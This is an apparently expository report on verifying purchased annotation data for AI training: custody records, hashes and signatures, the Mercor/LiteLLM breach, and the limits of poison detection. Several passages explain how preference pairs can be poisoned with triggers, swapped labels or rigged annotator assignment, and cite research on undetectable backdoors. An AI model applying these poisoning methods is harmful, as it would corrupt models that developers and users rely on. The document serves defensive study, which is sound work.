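# Verifying training data bought from annotation vendors: custody records, cryptographic attestation and their limits

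## How annotated data is bought and where it can be altered

Annotation vendors sell training data that people have made or checked. AI developers buy labels for text and images, written demonstrations of how to do a task, rubrics for grading answers, and preference pairs, which are two model answers to one prompt with a judgement of which is better. A model learns from a planted example as readily as from a genuine one, so buyers have reason to verify what they purchase. Verifying the data means establishing that the vendor's people produced it by the process the vendor described, and that nobody changed it before the buyer trained on it. No established method lets a vendor prove all of this. Partial methods come from software security, cryptography, statistics and contract practice, and some have been tried much more than others.

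### The trade in annotations

Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025) reports that Scale AI, one of the older vendors, began with contractors who labelled text and images for earlier systems, then gradually took on better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. The newer vendors started with these more expensive workers. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who grade the answers that models generate.

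Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market That Makes LLMs* estimates that outside spending on data for AI will grow from about $9.3 billion in 2026 to roughly $21.5 billion by 2031. Individual vendors are growing much faster. Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023, had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. By November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, was reporting more than 100 customers and $250 million in sales for the latest month, or $3 billion annualized, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Handshake, which started as a job site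 for graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion a year from AI training. Mercor's annualized sales alone equal about a third of Slator's 2026 figure for the whole market, which suggests that the estimate, published in March, is already too low, though multiplying one strong month by twelve probably overstates annual sales.

*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) lists customers beyond the leading laboratories, including large technology firms, developers of open models, application companies and Fortune 500 companies. Many of these customers start from an open model and train it further on purchased data, and some will have few people who could inspect the data they receive.

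The Information reported that individual teams or researchers at some large laboratories often sign their own contracts with vendors, while OpenAI and some others buy through a central data team. When teams and researchers buy separately, it may be hard to list which vendor supplied which training files.

### The path of one preference pair

Suppose a developer wants its model to give better household advice. One prompt asks which houseplant will survive in a dark hallway. Answer A recommends an aspidistra, which tolerates shade, and answer B recommends lavender, which needs full sun. An honest annotator marks A as better. Many parties handle this record between the order and the training run. Contracts differ, so this section describes a generic route rather than any single vendor's.

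The buyer's staff choose the prompts, generate the two answers, usually with their own model, and write instructions for judging them. Someone on the buyer's side can therefore corrupt the data without changing a label. For example, an instruction to favour answers that name a certain garden centre would bias thousands of judgements by honest annotators.

The vendor's project managers turn the order into tasks. The work is done on either the buyer's platform or the vendor's; Mercor (2026) has stated that many of its customers use their own. Mercor's project tools can include Slack for chat, Airtable for tables and Notion for notes, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. A vendor employee who can edit the tasks can reword an answer before any annotator sees it, or assign particular items to particular annotators.

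A vendor short of staff may subcontract part of the order. The buyer has no contract with the subcontractor and may not know its name. If the subcontractor works on its own software and sends back a finished file, the vendor has little evidence of how the file was produced beyond the subcontractor's own account. The subcontractor could invent labels, have a chatbot produce them, or change them afterwards.

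The annotator then reads two answers and chooses one. Futurism reported that Mercor has recruited experts without telling them whose model they are training. This secrecy makes it harder for a dishonest annotator to target a particular company, but they can still flip judgements or, if the job is to write demonstrations, write anything a reviewer will approve. One annotator sees only the items in one queue, unless they run several accounts or recruit others. A reviewer checks some or all of the judgements and can overrule them, so a dishonest reviewer can alter more items and explain each change as a correction.

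Next, a script exports the finished records from a database to a file, leaving out those that failed review. By this point, the people who read the items have finished doing so. An engineer at the vendor, or anyone who had stolen that engineer's password, could add one line of code that swaps A and B in every record containing a certain word.

The vendor sends the file to the buyer, typically through cloud storage, where anyone with write access can replace it. The buyer's engineers then filter it, merge it with other deliveries and convert it for training. In *AI Integrity*, a study of secret tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that junior researchers and engineers at a developer have hands-on access to this work and attract less notice than executives.

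An intruder can alter data at any of these stages that a stolen credential gives access to. The vendor can change anything before the transfer, and it also keeps the records that would reveal the change. A vendor is probably more likely to commit ordinary fraud than sabotage, because selling machine-made labels as expert judgements saves a great deal of money.

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers of AI systems' integrity and insiders as moderately likely, and they note that intelligence services recruit insiders. They argue that poisoning data of this kind mostly takes inside access, because developers get most of it from private sources. With purchased data, though, the pool of potential insiders is very large. Mercor says its network has nearly five million experts. Only a small fraction of them will work on any one order, but the buyer does not choose which ones.

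### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger or condition is present. For example, a prankster might want a model to answer in rhyme. If the prankster marks the rhyming answer as better in enough pairs of every kind, the model will rhyme all the time and the buyer will notice within minutes. If the prankster does this only where the prompt contains the words "blue teapot" and leaves every other pair honest, the model will write plain prose in ordinary tests and rhyme when a user mentions a blue teapot. The same method becomes dangerous when the planted behaviour is writing insecure code and the trigger occurs in one government's files.

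The arithmetic shows why a swapped judgement is enough. In a common use of preference pairs, the developer first trains a separate scoring model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number r. The developer treats the probability that a person prefers A to B as

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

so that a higher score for A means a better chance that A wins. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements more probable: it pushes up the answer marked as preferred and pushes down the other. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. Swapping the mark reverses the push, while the text of both answers stays exactly as it was. People also disagree honestly about which answer is better, so a swapped pair looks like a mistake or a matter of taste.

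Poisoning already happens outside laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from that text, and users could then bypass its safeguards. Someone who plants text on the public web cannot know whether a developer will collect it or filter it out. Purchased data removes much of that uncertainty, because developers buy it to train on. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that developers vet purchased data less strictly than text from the web. In experiments, a few hundred malicious documents have been enough to poison a model.

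### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from data of any length. One widely used formula, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A buyer who has the correct hash of a delivery can therefore detect a change to even one label by hashing the received file and comparing the two hashes, but can't tell which label changed. This check doesn't protect the buyer if the attacker could replace the hash along with the file.

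A digital signature deals with that weakness. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. They use the secret key and the file's hash to compute a signature, which only the holder of the secret key can make and anyone can check with the public key. If someone replaces the file or the hash, the check fails. A valid signature links the file to a key, but the labels may still be wrong, and a thief who has the key can produce equally valid signatures.

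A commitment fixes data now without revealing it. Suppose one annotator's judgement has to stay secret until a second annotator has judged the same pair. Publishing the hash of "A" would give the answer away, since anyone can hash "A" and "B" and see which one matches. The vendor therefore adds a long random number s and publishes c = H(s, m), where m is the judgement and H is the hash function. Later the vendor reveals s and m, and the buyer recomputes c to check that it matches. The random number hides the judgement until then, and the hash stops the vendor from finding a different judgement that fits the same c. The commitment lets the buyer detect a label changed after c was published, but not one that was already false.

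### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 an attack on LiteLLM reached Mercor. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to AI services, and developers download it millions of times a day. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code without fixing which version it ran. A compromised copy of Trivy ran in an environment that also held LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and the attackers obtained them. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March a malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and a second followed soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that a hacking group known as TeamPCP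 had planted the code. The code searched infected machines for credentials, including cloud keys and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers.

Mercor was using LiteLLM. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to contractors dated 25 June, Mercor wrote that the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data.

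The breach became public on 31 March, when TechCrunch reported it along with a claim by the extortion gang Lapsus$ to have taken about four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). The gang put the material up for auction. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reported that the gang said it had candidate profiles, video interviews, account credentials, source code and secret keys. The gang also published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The figures for the size of the theft come from the gang's claims. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* gave the claim as hundreds of gigabytes, and Mercor gave no total when it closed its investigation.

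Customers worried mainly about confidentiality. Mercor's clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Nolan noted unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and project details. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its proprietary training data had leaked. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* credits Wired with breaking both stories. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, which had counted at least seven class actions against Mercor by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

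On 25 June Mercor announced that it had completed its investigation, that the effect on customer information was "very limited", and that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Meta had ended the relationship by then or did so soon afterwards, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The two accounts are consistent only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. In August Australian police arrested two men they believe to be members of TeamPCP, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported.

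All of this concerns theft, a failure of confidentiality. The public record contains almost nothing about alteration, which would be a failure of integrity. Mercor mentioned no altered data in its closing statement or its letter to contractors. Social Media Today wrote that the hack "could have compromised data integrity" but offered no evidence.

Mercor's silence is weak evidence either way, because the letter was meant to warn people about their personal information and the company shared its findings about each customer's data privately. The attackers' motive suggests theft, since extortionists make their money from stolen secrets. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal groups off their list of main suspects because tampering with a model earns little for the skill it takes. But the intruder had access for most of a week, and cloud keys and database passwords often permit writing as well as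 reading. Mercor has not said publicly whether the stolen ones did. A customer that already held hashes of its deliveries on 23 March could have checked those files against them, but judgements that annotators made during that week could not have been hashed beforehand.

LiteLLM faced the same doubt about its own past releases and could do more to settle it. Its security certificates, whose auditor was the subject of a dispute, had not prevented the attack. But LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records that the team reviewed the last 20 versions, had the outside firm Veria Labs review them independently, and published SHA-256 hashes of the releases it had audited. The team also began work on signing each release, so that users could detect one that someone had published with stolen credentials or changed after publication. In June, Mercor listed its own improvements: audits of the outside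 software it depends on, regular replacement of credentials, tighter network controls, penetration tests and round-the-clock monitoring. These make another break-in less likely, but they don't give customers a way to check a file of preference pairs.

### The research gap

In two sentences on data from outside suppliers, Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to treat such data with heightened scrutiny, citing Scale AI as an example of a source, and call for research into how providers could "credibly assure procurers of data integrity". They suggest two directions but do not design either. One is an auditable chain of custody, which is an ordered record of everyone who held or changed the data, with evidence for each step. The other is a cryptographic guarantee of the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it.

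The advice on data that a developer already holds is more concrete. It includes storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people before anyone modifies a dataset, a log of every filter and transformation, and regular recomputation of hashes. A vendor could adopt all of these, but the buyer would still have to trust the vendor, because the vendor's own staff would run the storage, keep the log and compute the hashes. To assure a buyer credibly, a vendor needs evidence that it could not have produced if the company or anyone inside it had tampered with the data.

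## What "untampered" can mean

Before it can offer such evidence, a vendor has to decide what exactly the evidence should prove. Banerjee and Aarne use "training data integrity" for two things at once: nobody has secretly modified the data, and the data is free from poison. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the agency wrote with partners in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, also joins two ideas under "integrity": how far people can trust data because of its origins, and whether it has changed unexpectedly on its way to them. A vendor may be able to prove that nobody changed a file without knowing whether the file is safe to train on. It is easier to examine the promise as five separate claims:

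1. Nobody has changed the data since the vendor sealed it. (Sealing means committing to a finished delivery and signing the commitment.)
2. The data came from the people or organisation that the vendor names.
3. The vendor processed the data as described.
4. The data has a stated statistical property.
5. The data contains no poison.

### Evidence, trust and attackers

The seal is the evidence for claim 1, provided the vendor kept its signing key safe. If an intruder edited the database before sealing, the seal covers the altered version. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, published by C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of media, says that an attacker can also poison a model by changing how the data is split into training and test sets, or the order in which the model sees it. Sealing each record separately would not detect either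 change.

Signatures can support claim 2, especially if each annotator signs their own judgements. The NSA guidance recommends something similar, that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision. The buyer must then trust whoever matched the keys to real people, since a vendor that issues all the keys could invent annotators. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a standard for digital documents such as diplomas, warns that being verifiable "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". A valid digital diploma shows that a university's key signed a statement about a doctor, but not that the doctor, rather than someone else using the doctor's account, judged the answers.

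Claim 3 requires an attestation, a signed statement that something is true of the data or its processing. Its worth depends on who or what signs it. If the vendor's operations manager signs, the buyer must still trust the vendor. An outside auditor is better but can't watch every export. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, can sign a report of which program it is running, and the NSA guidance recommends such areas for processing AI data. If the buyer had approved the original program, this report would expose a change to it, such as a line an engineer added to swap A and B. The buyer would still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever reviewed the program.

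A buyer can sometimes check claim 4 by counting. If the vendor promises that two annotators agreed on at least 80% of pairs and supplies both sets of judgements, the buyer can calculate the agreement rate. If the vendor promises that 95% of the judgements are correct, someone has to judge a sample again, and the buyer must trust whoever drew the sample and whoever judged it. Such checks are good at detecting wholesale fraud, such as random labels, but bad at detecting a few hundred deliberately chosen alterations.

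No known evidence establishes claim 5 in general. The table shows whether proof of each claim would expose four kinds of attacker.

| Claim | Someone who alters the file after sealing | Someone at the vendor who alters records before sealing | A dishonest annotator | A dishonest vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unchanged since sealing | Yes | No | No | Only if it swaps the file after the buyer has the seal |
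| 2. Stated origin | Yes, unless they have a signing key | Only if annotators sign their own judgements | No, but the signature identifies the account | No, if the vendor issues the keys |
| 3. Processed as described | Only if the evidence includes a hash of the output | Yes, in the steps that the evidence covers | No | Only if an outsider or protected hardware produces the evidence |
| 4. Statistical property | Only if the change moves the statistic | Only if the change moves the statistic | Only if the bad labels move the statistic | Yes for large frauds, if the buyer controls the sample |
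| 5. No poison | Yes, if anyone could prove it | Yes, if anyone could prove it | Yes, if anyone could prove it | For poison only; machine-made labels can be harmless and still fraudulent |

The table leaves out the buyer's own staff. If they write biased instructions, the vendor can honestly prove claims 1 to 4 even though the data is biased.

### One poisoned pair

Suppose a chain of garden centres secretly pays an annotator whose identity the vendor has checked. The annotator receives the prompt about a houseplant for a dark hallway, this time with two answers that both recommend an aspidistra. Answer A adds advice on watering, and answer B adds that the chain stocks the plant. The annotator thinks A is better but chooses B, as they do whenever a prompt mentions a dark room, and signs the judgement with their own key. A reviewer sees correct advice and a useful tip on where to buy the plant,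 and approves the judgement. The export program runs as the vendor described. The vendor seals the file and sends it, and every hash and signature matches.

This pair is poisoned, even though nobody has changed it since sealing, it came from the named annotator, and it went through the described process. The process asked annotators to choose the answer they thought better, so the truth of claim 3 depends on whether the claim includes sincerity. If it does, claim 3 is false here, and nobody could prove it for any pair, because a log can record only that the annotator opened the pair, spent 40 seconds on it and chose B. If claim 3 covers only the steps that a machine or a witness can observe, it is true here and the vendor can prove it.

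Claim 4 probably survives too. One poisoned pair will do very little, so suppose the annotator gets 250 into a delivery of 100,000. The buyer has its own experts rejudge 1,000 random pairs. If honest people disagree on 20% of pairs, the experts will differ from the vendor on about 200, give or take 13. Only two or three of the 1,000 pairs will be poisoned, too few to notice among the honest disagreements.

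Software engineers have already had to separate these questions. SLSA is a framework for checking where software came from and how it was built. According to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, its controls cannot directly stop a producer who deliberately writes malicious code, so customers need another basis for trust, such as the producer's legal or reputational incentives. The framework also leaves three threats inside the producer unaddressed: two trusted people who collude, a reviewer who approves without looking, and a harmful change that looks benign. The bribed annotator relies on the last of these. An earlier draft, SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, called trust in the producer "an important but separate property from integrity". The gap is wider for annotations, because a code reviewer can at least test a change against what the program should do, while nobody has a specification for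 which of two good answers is better.

### Why the absence of poison is a different kind of claim

Claims 1 to 3 concern past events, which can leave records. Claim 4 concerns a number the parties agreed on beforehand. Claim 5 is a prediction about how a trained model will respond to every prompt anyone might type. It is also a claim that something is absent, and the list of possible triggers is endless. The certificates that the NSA guidance advises buyers to demand need only state that the data is free from "known" compromise, which limits the promise to what the seller has found out.

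Ordinary accuracy tests provide little evidence about claim 5 because, as *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains, a backdoored model stays accurate on inputs without the trigger. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier trained without poison got 93.35% of ordinary test images right. The one trained with poison in 0.1% of its images got 94.08% right, and the trigger worked 99.81% of the time.

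How strongly data poisons a model can also depend on the model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, had one model write short answers to ordinary questions while instructed to admire a particular subject, such as Ronald Reagan. They removed every visible reference to the subject and trained other models on what was left. With the Reagan data, the attack succeeded 96% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 6% of the time in Gemma-4-12B. With the Catholicism data, it succeeded 12% of the time in Qwen and 38% in Gemma. A vendor could hardly certify such a file without knowing which model the buyer planned to train.

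A correct procedure doesn't guarantee a clean result either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed training algorithm and still plant a backdoor by manipulating its random choices. Vendors also make random choices, for example when they assign pairs to annotators. A corrupt project manager could try thousands of random seeds and keep the one that sends the bribed annotator the most prompts about dark rooms, and the log would still show the random assignment that the vendor promised.

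### Backdoors and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that even with better tools, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about what clean data looks like. A feature here is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as cat's ears in a photograph, so a backdoor's trigger is also a feature.

Researchers have shown two examples using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the pictures of cats. The labels were still correct, and a cat in a hat is odd but possible. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. In the second, they changed nothing in the training data. Models had already learned to associate tennis balls so strongly with the "tennis ball" label that adding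 a ball to another picture could change the answer. An attacker can use that association as a trigger without having touched the dataset.

Khaddaj and colleagues support this with examples, not a proof, but the logic can be made exact. The same file could come from an honest history, in which annotators really do like being told where to buy an aspidistra, or a corrupt one, in which the garden centre paid for the same judgements. A test that uses only the file has the same probability p of raising an alarm in both. Its chance of a false alarm in the honest history is therefore p, and its chance of missing the poison in the corrupt history is 1 − p. These always add up to 1, as they would if the buyer ignored the file and tossed a coin.

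The argument also makes claim 5 hard to define. If "poison" means anything an attacker could use as a trigger, then tennis balls count, and probably no large dataset is clean. A narrower definition, covering only what somebody planted on purpose, makes the claim depend on that person's intentions, which the file does not record.

### Assumptions that would rescue detection

The argument applies to a test that uses only the file. A buyer who can justify an assumption about honest data, the attack or the people involved may do better than chance.

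Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by what they assume:

- Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation. Attackers who know about the defence can design examples that don't.
- The trigger has a certain form, such as being small. The hats break this assumption.
- Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean inputs. Some attacks that leave every label correct break it.
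- Common features are enough for good performance, so the buyer can train in a way that ignores anything rare. In real data, many useful features are rare.

A buyer of expert annotations is in a particularly bad position to ignore rare features, having paid for them.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how well the model does, on average, on examples with a given feature when k training examples contain that feature. The strength of the feature is

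s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. They justify the assumption by what an attack has to achieve: the model must respond poorly to the trigger without poison and strongly with it, so the gain must be large somewhere in between. In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, removing the examples that their method scored highest brought accuracy on images with the trigger to between 83% and 85%, from as low as 11%. In one of the eight, the assumption failed at first, because extra poisoned examples no longer made any difference, and they had to measure strength on smaller subsets of the data.

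This would be hard to defend for purchased preference pairs. Khaddaj and colleagues note that pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, which makes the breed a strong feature too. Similarly, 250 honest pairs about a rare drug interaction might be the strongest feature in a delivery, and a buyer who removed them would discard the best data. The method also took 100,000 training runs per experiment, which is feasible only for small models.

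Data that the buyer knows to be clean is a better basis for detecting tampering. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that an effective trigger attack is detectable, but their test requires such data, so the result does not refute Khaddaj and colleagues. The test trains one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data, then compares the labels that each rates as plausible for the same input. A successful trigger makes the suspect model confident in a label that is not on the clean model's list, so the two lists do not overlap. If both datasets were honest and independent, the probability of no overlap would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², where ε is the error rate allowed for each list, or just under 10% for ε = 0.05. The buyer also needs an input that contains the trigger, and may never think to try one.

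The clean set can be small. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 30 trusted images per class and found over 99.5% of poisoned images on average, with false alarms below 2%. But it assumes that the attacker targets a single class, and looks for a class that stands out from the median of all classes. Preference pairs have only two classes, "A is better" and "B is better". Two numbers always lie equally far from their median, so the larger one would score at most 1. The default threshold is 10, so the method couldn't flag anything without a redesign.

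A buyer can reasonably get a clean set by asking trusted staff to judge a few hundred pairs. Coverage is harder, because those pairs may include no dark hallways, and the staff may be unable to judge the specialist questions the company hired a vendor for. The buyer can't safely rely on knowing the attack instead, because the poison made by Draganov and colleagues survived filters built with full knowledge of its method and target. The buyer also can't skip detection and rely on robust training. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, in its formal setting, filtering out enough backdoored examples and training a model that resists the backdoor are statistically nearly equivalent problems.

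Assumptions about people are probably the easiest to justify. Suppose a fraction f of annotators is corrupt, three annotators judge each pair independently, and the majority decides. If the assignment is random, corrupt annotators form the majority on a pair with probability 3f² − 2f³. For f = 1%, that is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single annotator. The buyer then has to check whether it can trust the assignment and whether three accounts belong to three people, instead of whether the data looks natural. Records of origin and processing can help with both checks, but they don't prove claim 5, and they give little protection if the vendor is corrupt.

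### Honest error and tampering

An annotator can be honest and still give a wrong label. Someone who has never grown lavender, for example, may sincerely recommend it for a dark hallway. The NSA guidance warns that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or through malice, and an honest mistake and a deliberate one can produce identical records.

The rate of wrong labels is a poor guide to whether annotators made mistakes or someone tampered with the data. Suppose everyone prefers A, but tired annotators mark the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the subject. A delivery of 100,000 pairs would then contain 10,000 wrong labels. The reward model will learn that A wins 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference r(A) − r(B) of ln 9, or about 2.2. It is less confident than it would be with correct labels, but it still prefers the right answer. An attacker who reverses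 the labels on all 250 pairs about dark rooms produces a fortieth as many wrong labels, but can reverse the model's preference on that subject.

A buyer might therefore look for errors that cluster around one subject and lean the same way. Such clusters deserve attention, but honest mistakes cluster too. If annotators are told to "prefer practical answers", a whole team may decide that naming a shop is practical and produce the same pattern without anyone meaning to tamper with the data.

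*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in finished models. In its scheme, an authority looks for backdoors by measuring how far a provider's model lies from a reference pool of models. A model can also lie far from the pool because the provider secretly trained it for less time than agreed, to save money, or followed the instructions carelessly. The paper does not consider this a flaw, since these practices also harm customers.

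A buyer can reasonably ignore whether bad labels came from a mistake or from tampering when deciding whether to reject a delivery, but needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. If the annotation team misread the instructions, the vendor can rewrite them and relabel the affected pairs. If somebody bribed an annotator, every earlier delivery that annotator worked on is suspect, and the evidence of the payment will be in messages and bank records, not in the preference pairs.

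## Keeping a record of who did what to the data

A vendor needs to know who judged each pair so that it can find every delivery a bribed annotator worked on. It has to record this as the work happens, because nobody can reliably work out months later who opened which pair and what they first chose. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), recommends recording every operation on the data before training, known as the data's lineage, because each operation produces a different dataset.

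### The record for one preference pair

The table shows an imaginary record for the dark-hallway pair in which answer B mentions the chain of garden centres.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Pair 0048213 |
| Contents | SHA-256 hash of the prompt and both answers: 9c41…e07b |
| Source of the text | Buyer's batch 12; the buyer's own model wrote both answers |
| Annotator | A-7731, hired directly by the vendor |
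| Work session | 20931; face check passed at 09:02 |
| Instructions | Version 3.2 |
| Labelling tool | Version 5.8.1; answer B shown first |
| Times | Opened 09:14:05 and submitted 09:14:45 UTC, 9 November 2026 |
| Model assistance | None declared; pasting switched off |
| First label | B |
| Review | R-118 changed B to A at 14:20; reason given: "ignore shop names, rule 4" |
| Later steps | 11 November: duplicate filter 1.4 kept the pair. 12 November: export script 2.0 changed its format only |
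| Final label | A |

If the vendor kept only the final label, the buyer would not know that reviewer R-118 had reversed a judgement. This reversal looks proper, but a reviewer who changes 5% of all judgements and 80% of those about dark rooms deserves a closer look. The buyer can calculate those rates only if the vendor keeps the first labels too.

Recording the version of the instructions helps separate honest mistakes from tampering. If annotators favoured the garden centre only while version 3.1 was in force, the wording probably caused it. If annotator A-7731 favoured the garden centre under every version but colleagues did not, the wording probably doesn't explain it. Recording the order of the answers helps in a similar way, because some people tend to pick whichever answer they see first.

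The entry for model assistance reads "none declared" because that is all the vendor knows. The labelling tool logged the times and can enforce the ban on pasting, but the annotator could have asked a chatbot on a phone. A useful record separates what software logged from what a person stated, and marks a field "unknown" when nobody knows the answer. A vendor that fills gaps with the expected value makes its records look better but removes the clue that something went wrong.

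The buyer receives a pseudonym, A-7731, and the vendor keeps the list that links it to a person. If the pseudonym stays the same across deliveries, the buyer can search old files for the same annotator, but can also build a profile of that person's work. This is one reason to issue a new pseudonym for each project. The vendor then has to link the pseudonyms, and the buyer depends on it to search honestly.

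At about a kilobyte each, the custody records for a delivery of 100,000 pairs take up only about 100 megabytes. Getting every tool, reviewer and subcontractor to fill in the same fields is harder than storing the records.

### Formats that could carry the record

If vendors sent these records in a shared format rather than in spreadsheets of their own design, a buyer could check deliveries from several vendors with one program. Several organisations have written formats for describing data, but most describe a dataset as a whole, whereas an annotation record has to describe what happened to each item.

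The data provenance standards of the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, cover eight areas: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, type of data, intended use and restrictions (Bobbit, *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*). The working group chose these areas by asking what a company needs to know about where a dataset came from, how it was made and whether the company may legally use it, according to Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024). The standards seem to do that job, since in tests at IBM they cut the time needed to clear outside data for use by 58%, according to OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter*.

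OASIS, a standards body, has taken over the work through a committee whose charter provides for tags on databases, tables and columns. In a file where each row is a preference pair, a tag on the label column could record that a certain vendor produced all the labels, but not that R-118 reversed the label on pair 0048213. The committee hoped to finish in late 2025. It published a first draft of the successor standard, *Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, dated 7 May 2026, and took public comments until 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

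Croissant, a format for describing datasets from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, comes closer to what annotation needs. The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on Hugging Face alone. Version 1.1, from early 2026, can record the history of a dataset, a file or an individual record (MLCommons, 2026). Most existing descriptions probably contain no such history, because the feature is so new. An older extension, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), has fields for the annotation platform, the guidelines and any automatic labelling tools, but these describe the dataset as a whole.

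For histories, Croissant borrows a general model from the web standards body W3C. As W3C's *PROV-DM* sets out, the model contains entities, which are things such as files; activities, which have times and create or use entities; and agents, who are responsible for both. The houseplant record fits this easily:

1. The unlabelled pair is an entity.
2. Judging it is an activity, which starts at 09:14:05, ends at 09:14:45 and has A-7731 as its agent.
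3. The activity produces a second entity, the pair labelled B.
4. The review is another activity, with R-118 as its agent. It produces a third entity, the pair labelled A, derived from the second.

The model also supports provenance of provenance, so a vendor can mark part of a history as the subcontractor's account instead of its own. It has no built-in terms for a first label or a version of the instructions, so the buyer and the vendor would have to agree on them. Otherwise each vendor would invent its own terms, and the shared format would be less useful.

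SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that such a list covers what is in a product, while signed provenance also covers how it was made. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added a separate profile for datasets, with fields for how the data was collected and processed and for its known biases. CycloneDX can list a dataset as a component and attach a hash. A buyer could use either format to see which files went into a model, but neither has an obvious place to record 100,000 individual judgements.

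The C2PA coalition designed Content Credentials, which are signed statements about a file, for photographs and video. C2PA also allows a credential to hold the hash of a whole dataset, or to list many files as "ingredients" with a hash for each. A text file can't contain its own credential as a photograph can, so the credential is kept in a separate file. C2PA's guidance for version 2.2 lists tampering with annotations as a way to poison a model, but defines no fields for recording a judgement or a review. A vendor could sensibly use Content Credentials as a signed wrapper for its own records of that work, since C2PA suggests doing the same with SPDX files, which had no signature of their own in SPDX 2.3.

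*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bill of materials for AI, with a toolkit to produce it. Each training dataset gets a version, a source address and a signed hash. Datasets combine into packs, and signed links connect each pack to the training code and the finished model. If somebody discovers a bad dataset, the developer can follow the links to every model trained on it.

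Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with the older formats. They find that SPDX has checksums but no structured support for successive dataset versions, and that CycloneDX can list each revision as a component but cannot systematically record their order or tie them to particular models. Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, do not track dataset versions at all. According to their summary table, SPDX and CycloneDX have no means of detecting poisoning, here meaning tampering with a dataset, while TAIBOM detects it by checking signed hashes.

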